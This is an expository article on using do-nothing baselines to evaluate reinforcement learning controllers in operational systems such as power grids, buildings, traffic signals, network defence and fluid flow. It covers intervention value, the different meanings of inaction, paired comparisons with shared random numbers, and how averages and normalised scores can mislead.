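# Do-nothing baselines for evaluating reinforcement learning agents in control tasks

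## What a do-nothing baseline is and what it measures

A do-nothing baseline is a policy that never intervenes in the system under its control. Evaluators run it on the same scenarios as a trained agent and compare the results. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent is a program that learns from experience to take actions that earn it reward. The baseline is most useful in operational control, where the system, such as a power grid, a heating plant or a reservoir, keeps running whether or not the agent acts. The comparison shows whether the agent's actions help or harm the system, which the agent's score alone does not show.

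### A tank with one valve

In an invented example, rain fills a storage tank, a fixed outlet drains it, and an agent can adjust a relief valve once a minute for 100 minutes. This example can illustrate the standard terms, which *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025) explains for engineers new to the field.

The *state* is the snapshot the agent observes: the water level, the inflow and the position of the valve. An *action* is what the agent does in a given minute, which here means opening the valve a notch, closing it a notch or leaving it. A *policy* is the rule that chooses an action from what the agent observes. After each action the agent receives a *reward*, a number that is 1 if the water level lies inside a safe band and 0 if it does not. The *return* is the total reward over one episode, so a full run of the tank can earn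 at most 100. (In longer tasks researchers often discount later rewards, multiplying them by a factor below 1 for every step of delay. The tank does not need this.)

Rainfall differs from run to run, and the return differs with it. The *value* of a policy is its expected return:

V(π) = E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r₁₀₀]

Here π is the policy, r₁ is the reward in the first minute, and E is the average over scenarios and any randomness in the policy.

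Leaving the valve where it is counts as the *null action*, and the *do-nothing policy* takes the null action every minute. The French transmission operator RTE supplies such a policy with Grid2Op, its open-source simulator of power networks. The code describes it as "purely passive", and it returns an empty action at every step. *Intervention value* is the difference between the agent's value and the do-nothing policy's value on the same scenarios:

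Δ(π, 0) = V(π) − V(0)

The notation comes from *Learning When-to-Treat Policies* (Nie, Brunskill and Wager, 2019), which studies decisions such as when a doctor should start a treatment with serious side effects. The paper uses 0 for both withholding treatment at one moment and the policy that never treats.

"Baseline" also has an unrelated meaning in reinforcement learning. Policy-gradient methods train an agent by making actions more likely when the return that followed was high. Programmers usually subtract a reference number, also called a baseline, from the return before each update to make the updates less noisy. The choice of number can also change what the agent learns. *Beyond variance reduction* (2020) reports that in a small grid world with a near goal worth 0.8 and a far goal worth 1, agents trained with larger baselines were more likely to settle on the better goal. A do-nothing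 baseline is used only to evaluate the finished agent, not to train it.

Suppose that evaluators test the tank agent on 20 scenarios and it averages 95 out of 100, while the do-nothing policy averages 97 on the same scenarios. The agent's intervention value is −2, even though its score of 95 looks like that of a good controller.

In 16 of the 20 scenarios, the weather is calm and the level never leaves the band by itself, so doing nothing scores 100. The agent moves the valve anyway, which pushes the level out of the band for five minutes, and scores 95. In the four scenarios with storms, the do-nothing policy scores 85 and the agent scores 95, the most any policy could achieve. The agent therefore gains 10 points in each of four scenarios and loses 5 in each of sixteen, so on average it scores 2 points lower than doing nothing, since (4 × 10 − 16 × 5) / 20 = −2. If it had left the valve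 alone in calm weather, it would have averaged 99.

### Why inaction is hard to beat

The figures are invented, but the situation is common in operational control because engineers have already sized the lines, pumps and tanks for the load they expect, with a margin. A power grid therefore keeps delivering electricity when nobody touches it, whereas a video-game character that stands still usually scores nothing. RTE writes in a comment in the Grid2Op code that, unlike in most reinforcement learning environments, "doing nothing is often the best solution".

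Some simulated power grids need little intervention. In 2019 RTE ran the first competition in a series called Learning to Run a Power Network. Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2019) report in *Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers* that the do-nothing agent was "already robust most of the time". With that agent, overloads appeared on the vulnerable lines of the 14-substation test grid 3% of the time, mainly at weekday peaks. The organisers had set the line limits so that some overloads would occur, so the 3% figure depends on that choice and is not an estimate for any real network. For another small simulated grid, *Exploring grid topology reconfiguration using a simple deep reinforcement learning approach* (2020) found that one or two changes to the grid's connections were enough to get through most scenarios.

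*RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence. It added a rule that keeps the agent idle while every line is below 95% of its capacity, and measured survival, the share of a simulated month for which the grid stays up. The agents were trained with two standard learning algorithms, DQN and PPO. On the 14-substation grid, the rule raised survival from 0.07 to 0.86 for DQN agents and from 0.74 to 0.99 for PPO agents. The rule also applied during training, so some of the gain may come from better training rather than from fewer needless actions. On the larger grids, which are harder to control, survival stayed below 0.2 even with the rule.

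A failure that is unlikely at any one step can still be almost certain over a long run. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) compares grid agents over 100 held-out episodes of up to three weeks. The do-nothing policy lasted almost 1,600 steps on average but completed only 3 episodes. A PPO agent completed 37, and a decision tree distilled from a learned policy completed 59. Intervention clearly helps here, and the do-nothing policy's low completion rate shows that these scenarios need a controller.

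An agent that performs well overall can still do worse than doing nothing in some scenarios. Smart Dispatcher, an expert system that was one of the leading entries in the 2019 competition, scored below the do-nothing policy on one of ten test scenarios when Marot and colleagues rescored the entries for how well they used the grid's capacity. It acted often and switched back and forth when the grid was loaded, and the organisers suspected that its own actions were causing some of the overloads.

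This can happen even when intermediate measurements are good. Kong and Fresca (2026), in *Audited Gradients, Anchored Policies*, train controllers for fluid flows through a learned model instead of a computationally intensive simulation. One such model's predictions of the effect of small changes in the control had a correlation of 0.996 with the full simulation, but a controller optimised through it without further safeguards made the objective 0.52% worse.

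The same thing can happen when the system under control is software. *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) tests a controller that can override the choices of a tool-using AI agent, so doing nothing means leaving the agent unmodified. When the controller intervened on 93% of steps, the overall score fell by 0.07 relative to the unmodified agent. With a stopping rule that cut interventions to 23% of steps, the score rose by 0.03. According to the paper, the frequency of intervention may not be the whole explanation.

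### Four references and what each can show

Doing nothing is one of several policies an evaluator might compare an agent with. The table adds three more to the tank example. The default policy in that example is a float switch that opens the valve at a fixed water level.

| Reference | Question it answers | Value | Agent (95) minus reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random policy | Has the agent learned anything? | 40 | +55 |
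| Do-nothing policy | Do the agent's interventions help? | 97 | −2 |
| Default policy | Should the agent replace what runs the system now? | 98 | −3 |
| Best achievable policy | How much room for improvement is left? | 99 | −4 |

The random policy makes the agent look excellent because random actions wreck a working system. In the tank, random actions score 57 points lower than leaving the valve alone. The agent's 55-point lead over the random policy comes entirely from avoiding that damage, and it still scores 2 points lower than doing nothing. Marot and colleagues likewise found that doing nothing on a grid was much better than taking random actions. Random baselines are still used, though. *Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (2026), for example, compares its method with a random policy, an ordinary PPO agent and a greedy search over the next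 step. Readers can rank the methods from that comparison, but they would also need the do-nothing result to tell whether any of them improves on an untouched grid.

Distance from the best achievable policy has a different weakness. Nie and colleagues call this distance *regret*, and a line of algebra relates it to intervention value. With V* for the best achievable value:

V* − V(π) = [V* − V(0)] − Δ(π, 0)

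The term in brackets is the most an agent could improve on doing nothing. Without knowing it, an evaluator can't tell from regret whether the agent helped or harmed. The tank agent has a regret of 99 − 95 = 4. An agent that also scores 95 on a leakier tank, where the best achievable value is again 99 but doing nothing earns only 80, has the same regret and an intervention value of +15.

*The Smart Buildings Challenge* (Goldfeder, Rai and colleagues, 2026) describes a current competition in which entrants control heating and ventilation in buildings that their programs have never seen. The reward at each step combines penalties for discomfort, energy cost and carbon emissions, so it can never rise above zero. A score of zero would mean perfect comfort at no cost, which the organisers call unattainable, and the leaderboard ranks entries by their average distance from it. This ranking does not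 show whether a controller did better than leaving the plant off, or better than the controls a building manager would already have. The organisers supply an "All Off" policy for the first comparison and four hand-written controllers that a practitioner might plausibly use for the second.

Those four controllers are candidates for the *default policy*, the one that would run the system without the new agent. Energy researchers often prefer to compare agents against this policy. *CityLearn* (2020) describes the scoring in the 2020 CityLearn Challenge, a contest in managing the energy use of groups of buildings. The organisers divided every score by that of a rule-based controller, so 0.88 meant a 12% improvement. *Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning for Secure and Stable Power System Operation* (2026) compares a business-as-usual policy with two kinds of trained agent on the same 500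 unseen load patterns. Business as usual earned a negative average return, while both kinds of agent earned strongly positive ones.

A baseline labeled "no control" can still be an active policy. In *EVLearn* (2024), a study of electric-car charging, the "no control" baseline is a default policy in which each car charges at full power as soon as it gets home.

### Is doing nothing too weak an opponent?

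Trained agents often lose to a policy that never acts, so evaluators can't assume that a serious controller will beat one. The comparison matters even when the agent wins easily. Anyone who claims that an agent's interventions improve a system is claiming that its intervention value is positive, and only the do-nothing baseline tests that claim directly. An evaluator can also use the do-nothing value as a safety threshold, below which an agent counts as harmful. *Centrally Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025) lists the do-nothing agent among the baselines that a new method should at least match.

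Beating the do-nothing policy does not justify using machine learning, because simple rules can beat it too. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) reports that a non-learning expert system scored about 25 in the 2020 power-network competition, where the do-nothing policy scored 0. On one of the two tracks, five of the eleven entries on the published leaderboard scored between 7 and 20, so on average they beat inaction but fell short of the expert system's score. At least three of those five used reinforcement learning, since nine of the top ten teams on that track did. Hand-written rules can also account for much of a strong agent's score. *Managing power grids through topology actions* (2023) reports significant gains from two such rules, one that prepares the grid for the loss of any single line and one that restores the grid's original layout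 once conditions are calm.

To show that learning improves control, an evaluator has to compare the agent with a good controller that does not learn, under the same conditions. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* (2026) uses a thermostat-like controller that adjusts its settings when a room's temperature drifts more than half a degree outside the comfort band. This controller receives the same measurements as the learning agents and operates under the same limits, so a difference in performance reflects what learning adds to simple reactive logic.

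*To Learn or Not to Learn* (2026) presents a test meant to predict, before any training, whether conventional model-based control will be good enough for a given problem. To check the test's predictions, the study systematically tunes both learning agents and model predictive control, which repeatedly plans ahead with an explicit model of the system, on three benchmarks. It then counts how many of five training runs of the best learning agent achieve a lower cost than model predictive control.

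## Defining the do-nothing policy for a given system

In the tank example, the null action is to leave the valve where it is. Many systems have more than one possible null action. A heating controller that "does nothing" might switch the boiler off, keep it at its current output or let the old thermostat control it, and the agent's intervention value depends on which one the evaluator picks. The evaluator should therefore define inaction before running the comparison and publish the definition with the result.

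### Five meanings of inaction

Researchers use "doing nothing" or "no control" for at least five conditions:

- *Zero input*: the equipment under the agent's control delivers nothing. A heater gives no heat and a motor gives no torque.
- *Holding the last setting*: the equipment stays where the most recent command left it.
- *The environment's no-op*: the simulator has an action that its designers labelled "no operation". What it does depends on the code.
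- *The default policy*: the timer, rule or human operator that would otherwise have the job controls the system.
- *The no-agent condition*: the whole system runs as if nobody had ever deployed the agent, and people adapt to that.

Zero input, holding and the no-op are candidates for the null action. The default policy and the no-agent condition usually involve active control, but they can overlap with the null action. For example, if an agent works by overriding a thermostat, the default policy controls the temperature when the agent sends no override.

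An invented example shows how much the scores can differ. An electric heater warms an office for ten working hours. The outdoor temperature is 5 °C for the first five hours and 10 °C for the rest. The room loses 0.2 kW of heat for each degree it is warmer than the outside air, and its temperature settles immediately. Electricity costs $0.20 per kWh, and each degree outside the comfort band of 20–22 °C adds a penalty of $0.50 per hour. The trained agent holds the room at 20.75 °C, which costs $5.30.

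| Meaning of "doing nothing" | What happens in the office | Cost | Agent's saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero input | The heater is off, and the room is at 5 °C, then 10 °C | $62.50 | 92% |
| Environment's no-op | The simulator's frost guard holds the room at 12 °C | $41.80 | 87% |
| Holding the last setting | The heater stays at its initial 3 kW, and the room is at 20 °C, then 25 °C | $13.50 | 61% |
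| Default policy | The thermostat holds 21 °C | $5.40 | 2% |
| No-agent condition | The caretaker turns the thermostat down to 20 °C when the day warms up | $5.20 | −2% |

The same agent saves 92% or loses 2%, depending on the baseline. The large savings mostly reflect an office's need for heating in winter. A building manager deciding whether to buy the agent needs the comparison with the thermostat and, if possible, with the thermostat and the caretaker together.

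Li and Zhang (2026), in *Quantifying the Energy Floor*, found a similar reversal in a simulator calibrated to a real office building in California. On a mild July day, the building's rule-based schedule cost $41.27. A reinforcement learning agent trained with SAC cost $37.18, 9.9% less. Li and Zhang then ran a minimum-action policy, which kept both of the agent's controls, the supply air and hot water temperatures, at their lowest permitted settings all day. It cost $35.51, so the agent cost 4.7% more than a policy that made no decisions. None of the three caused any comfort violations.

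The second comparison also helped to explain the agent's behaviour. The agent's training data began with examples from the schedule, which heated the water far more than the weather required. An agent that started without those examples cost $35.57, almost the same as the minimum-action policy. The result covers a single summer day. In colder weather the boiler would have to run to keep people comfortable, so the lowest settings would no longer be sensible.

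This building also shows why an evaluator should not assume that an action of 0 means "off". The simulator scales each control from −1 to 1, and the hot-water control covers 310 to 355 K (37 to 82 °C). The minimum-action policy sends −1. If the scaling is linear, a policy that sends 0 sets the hot-water control to about 59 °C.

### Specifying inaction step by step

The evaluator begins by listing everything that keeps running without the agent, such as safety devices, neighbouring controllers and outside disturbances. In a turbulence experiment by Kong and Fresca, for instance, a fixed force stirs the fluid and the agent adds four adjustable forces. In the notation of the study, the total force at height y is:

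f(y, t) = sin(4y) + a₄(t) sin(4y) + a₅(t) sin(5y) + a₆(t) sin(6y) + a₇(t) sin(7y)

The agent chooses the amplitudes a₄ to a₇. Zero input means setting all four to zero and leaving the first term in place. Setting the total force to zero would be a strong intervention, because it would remove the stirring that sustains the turbulence.

The list should extend beyond the part of the system that the agent controls. In *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings*, Khabbazi and Kircher (2026) simulated a two-zone building during a five-day cold spell. An advanced controller ran one zone, a quarter of the floor area, while the default controller kept the other zone at its usual temperature. Heating costs in the first zone fell by $1.83, or 18%. But the first zone was now cooler and drew heat from its neighbour, which raised heating costs there by $1.21. The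 whole building saved $0.62, about 1.5%. They also cite a review of 80 papers on field demonstrations in commercial buildings. In 46, the researchers controlled only part of a building, and none of the 46 explicitly accounted for this heat transfer.

The definition must also specify what happens to the last command, because some actions continue after the agent stops issuing commands. In CAGE Challenge 4, a public benchmark in which a team of software agents defends a simulated computer network, restoring a machine takes five time steps. *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (Rice, Park and Kwasinski, 2026) explains that the simulator discards any command that arrives while an agent is still busy and records a "Sleep" for that step. A Sleep in the log can therefore mean that the agent chose to wait, that it was busy with an earlier action, or that the simulator discarded its command.

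Discarded commands can also affect the score, because the simulator deducts one point for every Restore command, even those it discards. Rice and colleagues tested this on H-MARL, a learned defender that normally waits until its agents are free. When they turned off this waiting, the simulator carried out exactly the same actions at every step, but the score fell by 145.98 points per episode, roughly doubling H-MARL's losses. A definition of inaction therefore has to cover the commands the policy sends as well as the actions the simulator carries out.

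The last command also matters at the start of a test, because some controller has to run the system until then. In *Online Identification Can Replace a Floor-Plan Prior on Unseen Buildings*, a study of heating control, every run begins with a week under the building's own controller, so all policies start from the same conditions. In Aharoni's (2026) simulation study, *Timing Sensitivity in Actuated Traffic Signal Control*, each controller instead ran the signals itself for nine hours before the measured hour. At the heaviest load, one controller started that hour with about 447 vehicles on the road or waiting to enter, and the fixed-time reference with about 305. Results from separate starts therefore include the effect of queues each controller built up beforehand, while a shared start isolates what it does during the test. Either choice is reasonable if the evaluator states it.

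The evaluator must then decide whether the baseline includes people's responses when the agent does nothing. Drivers take turns at a junction when the signals fail, office workers open windows when it gets hot, and grid operators step in when a line overloads. Most simulators leave such responses out. Running the null action in such a simulator gives the value of the do-nothing policy, which may be much lower than the value of the no-agent condition. An evaluator who can't model the responses should say so and not describe the result as what would happen without the agent.

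Finally, the evaluator writes the definition in enough detail for others to reproduce the baseline. *Online Identification Can Replace a Floor-Plan Prior on Unseen Buildings* (2026) is a good example. It gives the simulator's version and exact release, the building case, the electricity price, the week of warm-up and the two-week test at five-minute steps. A definition of inaction should also give the command sent at each step, the starting state, what happens to unfinished actions and any safety systems that stay on. For the tank, it could be as short as this: "The valve starts half open and stays there for all 100 minutes. The fixed outlet keeps draining, and no operator intervenes."

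### How different fields define it

In grid operation, the do-nothing policy does almost literally nothing. RTE's version sends an empty action, which leaves the switches as they are, though simulated protection devices still disconnect lines that remain overloaded. If an agent has already rearranged the grid, an empty action keeps those changes rather than restoring the original layout. The documentation of L2RPN Baselines' *Do Nothing*, an example agent for RTE's competitions, calls this policy a lower bound, although a harmful agent can score below it.

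Traffic signals must always show something, so researchers usually compare agents with fixed timing. *SIGMA* (2026) defines this as a precomputed cycle in which the order and length of the green phases never respond to traffic. Some researchers prefer actuated control, in which detectors extend or end a green phase as vehicles arrive. *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026) uses actuated control because it represents current practice, and optimises its timings for each demand pattern. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (2026) reports results against each of these default policies.

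In building research, a claim that an agent "beats no control" could refer to very different baselines. Each building model in BOPTEST, a widely used set of simulated buildings, has a built-in controller. According to *Benchmarking Model Predictive Control Algorithms in Building Optimization Testing Framework (BOPTEST)* (2023), an agent acts by overwriting that controller's signals, so an agent that overwrites nothing leaves the default policy running. *What price to pay?* (2025) describes the default in one BOPTEST case as a rule that holds 21.2 °C when people are present and 20.5 °C when they are not. In the Smart Buildings Challenge, by contrast, the "All Off" policy of Goldfeder and colleagues does not run the heating and ventilation plant at all.

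In network defence, the usual reference is a defender that sleeps, but researchers disagree about which commands count as inaction. *Interpreting Agent Behaviors in Reinforcement-Learning-Based Cyber-Battle Simulation Platforms* (2025) describes Sleep as performing no action in the second CAGE challenge. *Structural Generalization in Autonomous Cyber Incident Response* (2024) counts both Sleep and Monitor as no-ops in that challenge, although under Monitor the defender watches the network for malicious activity. In the fourth challenge, a learned defender called KEEP returns no action while it is busy, which its own software converts to Monitor.

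*Beyond CAGE* (2022) reproduces the organisers' results for the second challenge. The sleeping defender scored −3,112 and a PPO defender scored −95, where 0 is a perfect defence. The gap shows that the network needs defending, but not that a learned defender is better than existing practice, because, as Rice and colleagues point out, companies already use automated playbooks that isolate or rebuild a machine when a known warning appears. Such a playbook would be the default policy.

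Fluid-flow researchers have the clearest definition. Kong and Fresca pair each controlled run with an uncontrolled run that starts from the same state and has every action set to zero. The percentage gain in run i is:

Gᵢ(π) = 100 × [Jᵢ(0) − Jᵢ(π)] / Jᵢ(0)

Here J is the quantity the controller should reduce, such as drag. A negative gain means the flow would have been better without control. Other scales can hide this. *Heuristic Learning for Active Flow Control Using Coding Agents* (Garnier, Viquerat and Hachem, 2026) compares controllers across 13 problems on a scale where zero is the score of the best reinforcement learning agent. A positive score means a controller beat that agent, but it doesn't by itself show whether either beat the uncontrolled flow. For some problems, the paper also reports physical results such as drag.

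| Field | Usual reference | What stays active | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power grids | Empty action at every step | Protection devices | *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*: 3 of 100 episodes completed, against 37 for a PPO agent |
| Traffic signals | Fixed timing | Signals on a preset cycle | *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections*: average delay of 50.7 seconds per vehicle, against 27.2 for a PPO agent |
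| Buildings | Existing thermostat rule or schedule | The whole heating and cooling plant | Li and Zhang: $41.27 a day, against $37.18 for a SAC agent |
| Network defence | Defender that sleeps | The scripted attacker | *Beyond CAGE*: −3,112, against −95 for a PPO agent |
| Fluid flow | Uncontrolled flow | The flow itself and any fixed forcing | Garnier and colleagues: about 30% less drag in a turbulent channel with the best reinforcement learning agent |

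The rows are not comparable with one another because the do-nothing baseline is a working controller for the traffic and building agents but no controller for the network and flow agents.

### Systems with no natural null action

A standing robot has no natural do-nothing action. It falls if its motors deliver zero torque, and if they hold their last torque, it falls as soon as its weight shifts. A moving car whose driver lets go of the wheel poses a similar problem, as does a traffic signal, which gives one road a permanent green light if it holds its last setting. Beating a do-nothing policy in systems like these shows only that the system needs a controller.

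For the robot, an evaluator could still use a simple feedback controller that keeps each joint at a fixed angle as the main reference, with a descriptive name such as "hold posture". The evaluator can report the zero-torque result separately, as evidence of how much the task depends on control. Li and Zhang took this approach with their building. They could not switch off the fans and pumps, so they called their reference a minimum-action policy and stated its settings. Medical researchers often face the same difficulty, and compare a new treatment with standard care when withholding treatment would be unacceptable.

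Another solution is to redesign the agent's actions so that zero means no intervention. The robot's agent could send small corrections to the posture controller instead of raw torques, so a zero correction would leave the robot standing. This may also make training easier. Zhao, Gammulle and Fernando (2026), in *When does deep reinforcement learning pay off in HVAC supervisory control?*, trained agents on small cooling problems based on an office in Brisbane. In one of them, an agent managing a tank of chilled water learned much more readily when it set the tank's charging rate, where zero meant no intervention, than when it set a target for the chiller's load. They present this as a practical observation and did not test it in a separate experiment. The redesign turns the null action into a default policy, so the intervention value depends on how good the posture controller or cooling rule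 is.

### How a weak reference inflates the result

An evaluator can make a mediocre agent look impressive by comparing it with a badly tuned default policy. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a general guide to the field, likens a baseline to the control in an experiment and recommends tuning it with at least as much care and computing power as the new method gets.

Aharoni's traffic study, which does not involve reinforcement learning, shows how large the effect can be by varying the timing of the reference while keeping the traffic the same. It simulates part of central Tel Aviv and scores controllers by average time per trip, including queues to enter the network and a penalty for unfinished trips. At the heaviest load, the best responsive controller scored 386 seconds.

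| Fixed plan (total green time per cycle) | Time per trip | Apparent gain of the responsive controller |
|---|---|---|
| 90 seconds | 3,233 seconds | 88% |
| 60 seconds | 1,397 seconds | 72% |
| 40 seconds | 473 seconds | 18% |

All three plans count as "fixed timing". An evaluator who reported only the 90-second plan could claim an 88% improvement, most of which a new timer setting would also achieve. The new controller's settings also matter. With one limit on its green time, another responsive controller did 57% worse than the 60-second plan, and with a shorter limit it did 71% better. Aharoni's simulator is not calibrated to real traffic, and its cars lose almost no time when a light turns green, which favours short green phases. The percentages are therefore poor estimates for real streets, but they show how much a comparison can change when only the timings change.

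Studies of learning agents show smaller versions of the same effect. In *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections*, the agent reduces delay by 46.3% relative to fixed timing and by 34.4% relative to actuated control. The contrast is sharper in *A Methodology for the Development of RL-Based Adaptive Traffic Signal Controllers* (2021), where an agent in one scenario achieved shorter travel times than a fixed plan based on Webster's method, a standard formula for signal timing. The agent only matched the best fixed plan, and it did worse than Max-Pressure, a non-learning rule that responds to traffic.

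In buildings, the weak reference is often a constant temperature setting. Zhao and colleagues tested an agent that could cool an office in advance, while electricity was cheap. Over three hot days, the agent cost 5.6% less than a constant 24 °C setting. A hand-tuned timer rule, which cooled the office to 22 °C in the cheap period and let it warm to 25 °C in the expensive one, cost 12.0% less than the constant setting. The agent looks worth deploying if the constant setting is the only reference, but it cost about 7% more than the timer rule.

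A fixed setting can be a stronger default than a more elaborate rule. In another of Zhao and colleagues' problems, two common rules for adjusting the temperature of chilled water used slightly more energy than leaving it fixed. The agent used 0.18% less energy than the fixed setting and 0.76% less than the worse rule, although they caution that the modelling error is of a similar size. The strongest default can also change with conditions. Goldfeder and colleagues report that their most elaborate controller is usually the strongest baseline, but a fixed setpoint is strongest in hot and humid weather.

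An evaluator can guard against these problems by running at least two references, normally the do-nothing policy and a well-tuned default policy, and publishing the raw score of each. Readers can then recalculate the gain against the reference that fits their situation. If the agent beats one reference and loses to another, the evaluator should name the reference in every claim of improvement. The evaluator should also choose the references before seeing the agent's results. Aharoni picked the 40-second plan as the best of three after seeing the scores, and therefore calls the 18% gain exploratory.

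## Running and scoring the comparison

With the definition of inaction written down, an evaluator can run the comparison in five steps:

1. Choose the test scenarios before seeing any results, from data that played no part in training or tuning the agent.
2. Run the agent and the do-nothing policy on every scenario, with the same weather, demand and random equipment failures.
3. In each scenario, subtract the do-nothing policy's return from the agent's.
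4. Average these differences and give an interval for the average.
5. Count the scenarios in which the agent helped, harmed or changed nothing.

The average in step 4 estimates the intervention value. Researchers call this scenario-by-scenario method a *paired comparison*.

### Test scenarios and seeds

The 2020 power-network competition shows why the test scenarios have to be new to the agent. During a validation phase, teams could submit entries repeatedly and see their scores. The organisers then ran each team's last entry once on hidden scenarios of the same kind. Marot and colleagues report that the best teams kept their order and scored about the same, except for one team that lost 10 points. They attribute the drop to overfitting, meaning that the team's agent was too closely fitted to the validation scenarios to do as well on similar ones.

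Evaluators repeat the same disturbances by setting a *seed*, a number that determines the sequence a random number generator produces. The scoring tool in Grid2Op takes one set of seeds for the environment and another for the agent, since some policies choose their actions partly at random. The tool also saves the do-nothing results and reuses them for later agents. According to its documentation, it does not always detect changes to the seeds or the simulator's settings. An evaluator who relaxes the overload rules without clearing the saved results could therefore compare an agent under the new rules with a do-nothing policy under the old ones.

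### Why pairing narrows the interval

Let A be the agent's return in a scenario and N the do-nothing policy's return. Over M scenarios, the average difference and its variance are:

D̄ = (1/M) × Σ (A − N)

Var(D̄) = (σ_A² + σ_N² − 2c σ_A σ_N) / M

Here σ_A and σ_N are the standard deviations of the two returns across scenarios, and c is the correlation between them. If the evaluator runs the policies on separately drawn scenarios, c is zero and the last term disappears. If both policies face the same scenarios, c is usually positive, because a stormy week lowers both returns. Subtracting one return from the other then removes much of the storm's effect.

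Suppose the agent's and the baseline's returns each have a standard deviation of 20 points and the evaluator runs 100 scenarios. Without pairing, the 95% interval around the average difference is about ±5.5 points. With pairing, if the two returns have a correlation of 0.9, it is about ±1.8 points. If an agent improves on doing nothing by 3 points, only the paired test would show the improvement clearly. The unpaired test would need about 1,000 scenarios to be as precise.

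The evaluator computes the interval from the differences as D̄ ± t × s/√M, where s is their standard deviation and t is about 2 for a 95% interval unless there are few scenarios.

The benefit of pairing varies widely between systems. *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (2024) simulated a population in which some women receive a package that prevents severe bleeding after childbirth. When 10% of women received it, careful pairing gave the same precision on maternal deaths with 38 times fewer simulations. At 90% coverage, the reduction was only threefold. A small intervention leaves the two simulated populations nearly identical, so their random variation cancels almost completely. Pairing should likewise help most with agents that rarely act.

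At the other extreme, *A Hybrid Tabu Scatter Search Algorithm for Simulation-Based Optimization* (2025) reports that shared random numbers reduced the variance by 10.2% in a model of runway scheduling. If the schedules it compared were equally variable, the reduction corresponds to a correlation of about 0.1.

An evaluator can estimate how much pairing helped without rerunning the simulations, although *Investigating the effectiveness of Variance Reduction Techniques* (2013) repeats a textbook warning that rerunning them without shared random numbers is the only way to measure the benefit. Adding the variance of the agent's returns to the variance of the do-nothing returns gives the variance that independent runs would have produced. Comparing this sum with the variance of the paired differences shows roughly how much pairing helped. If the two sets of returns are negatively correlated, pairing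 has widened the interval.

### When the two runs drift apart

Giving both runs the same seed does not guarantee the same disturbances. As *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (2026) explains, many simulators draw all their random numbers from one central generator, which can undo the pairing. Suppose that each valve movement in the tank uses one random number to decide whether the valve sticks. If the agent moves the valve in minute 10 and the do-nothing policy does not, the agent's run is from then on one number ahead in the sequence, and the two tanks get different rain.

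Event-keyed hashing is the remedy in the paper's title. The simulator calculates each random number from a label for the event, such as "rainfall, minute 11", so the event gets the same number in both runs whatever else has happened. A simpler method is to generate the disturbances in advance and store them, as Grid2Op does with electricity demand, generation and maintenance schedules.

Some disturbances depend on the agent's actions, so no generator can make them identical across runs. One track of the 2020 competition included an opponent that disconnected one of the most heavily loaded lines at random times. The agent's earlier actions affect which lines are heavily loaded, so the opponent may attack different lines in the two runs. An evaluator could replay a fixed list of attacks instead, but that would test the agent against a less adaptive opponent.

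Chaotic systems are harder to handle, because tiny differences grow until the two runs have little in common. In a turbulent flow, a small push at the start can produce completely different eddies later, and the correlation between the runs then falls towards zero. The average difference is still an unbiased estimate of the intervention value, but its interval is as wide as if the runs were independent. The counts in step 5 are affected more, because the agent may appear to have harmed a run in which the eddies happened to be worse.

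An evaluator can detect this by plotting the correlation between the two policies over time, as *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* does for its three outputs. The evaluator can also run the do-nothing policy twice in each scenario, changing the starting state very slightly the second time. If this comparison also produces many "helped" and "harmed" scenarios, the evaluator can conclude little about the agent's actions from its counts.

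The usual solution is to run each scenario many times under both policies and subtract the two averages. The runs stay paired on whatever they still share, such as the weather, and the other variation averages out. The evaluator can also restart both policies from a common state and compare them over a window too short for the runs to diverge, though this misses delayed effects. If the two policies' results are still almost uncorrelated, pairing offers no advantage and the evaluator needs more runs.

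### How an average hides harm

Suppose an agent scores 10 points more than the do-nothing policy in each of eight scenarios and 30 points less in each of the other two. Its average difference is (8 × 10 − 2 × 30) / 10 = +2, so a reader who sees only the average would think the agent is slightly helpful. The average hides the counts (eight scenarios helped, two harmed, none unchanged) and the fact that each loss is three times as large as each gain.

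The interval gives a further warning. The ten differences have a standard deviation of about 17 points, so the 95% interval runs from about −10 to +14. The test does not even establish that the agent helps on average. More scenarios would narrow the interval, but if a fifth of them kept losing 30 points, the average would stay at +2 and continue to hide the losses. The evaluator should therefore publish the counts and the worst difference along with the average, and ideally the whole list of differences. (A test with no harmed scenarios does not rule out rare harm either.)

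To count scenarios as unchanged, the evaluator has to decide in advance how small a difference to ignore. In the tank task, a margin of one point would keep a single minute outside the safe band from counting as harm. It also helps to divide the unchanged scenarios into those where both policies succeeded, so the agent was unnecessary, and those where both failed, so the agent was ineffective.

### Normalised scores

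The intervention value has the same units as the return, which makes results from different systems hard to compare. A *normalised score* divides it by the gap between the do-nothing policy and some better reference:

Normalised score = [V(π) − V(0)] / [V(ref) − V(0)]

On the normalised scale, doing nothing scores 0%, matching the reference scores 100%, and an agent that does worse than doing nothing scores below zero. In the leakier of the two tanks described earlier, doing nothing scored 80, the agent scored 95 and the best achievable policy scored 99. The agent's normalised score is therefore (95 − 80)/(99 − 80) = 15/19, or about 79% of the possible improvement over doing nothing.

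The normalised score becomes unstable when the do-nothing policy scores close to the reference. In the original tank, doing nothing scored 97, so the agent's normalised score is (95 − 97) / (99 − 97) = −100%. If a different set of scenarios had put the do-nothing policy at 98 and left the other values the same, the normalised score would be −300%, and at 98.5 it would be −700%. The agent would look drastically worse at −700% than at −100%, although it would have fallen only 1.5 points further behind the do-nothing policy.

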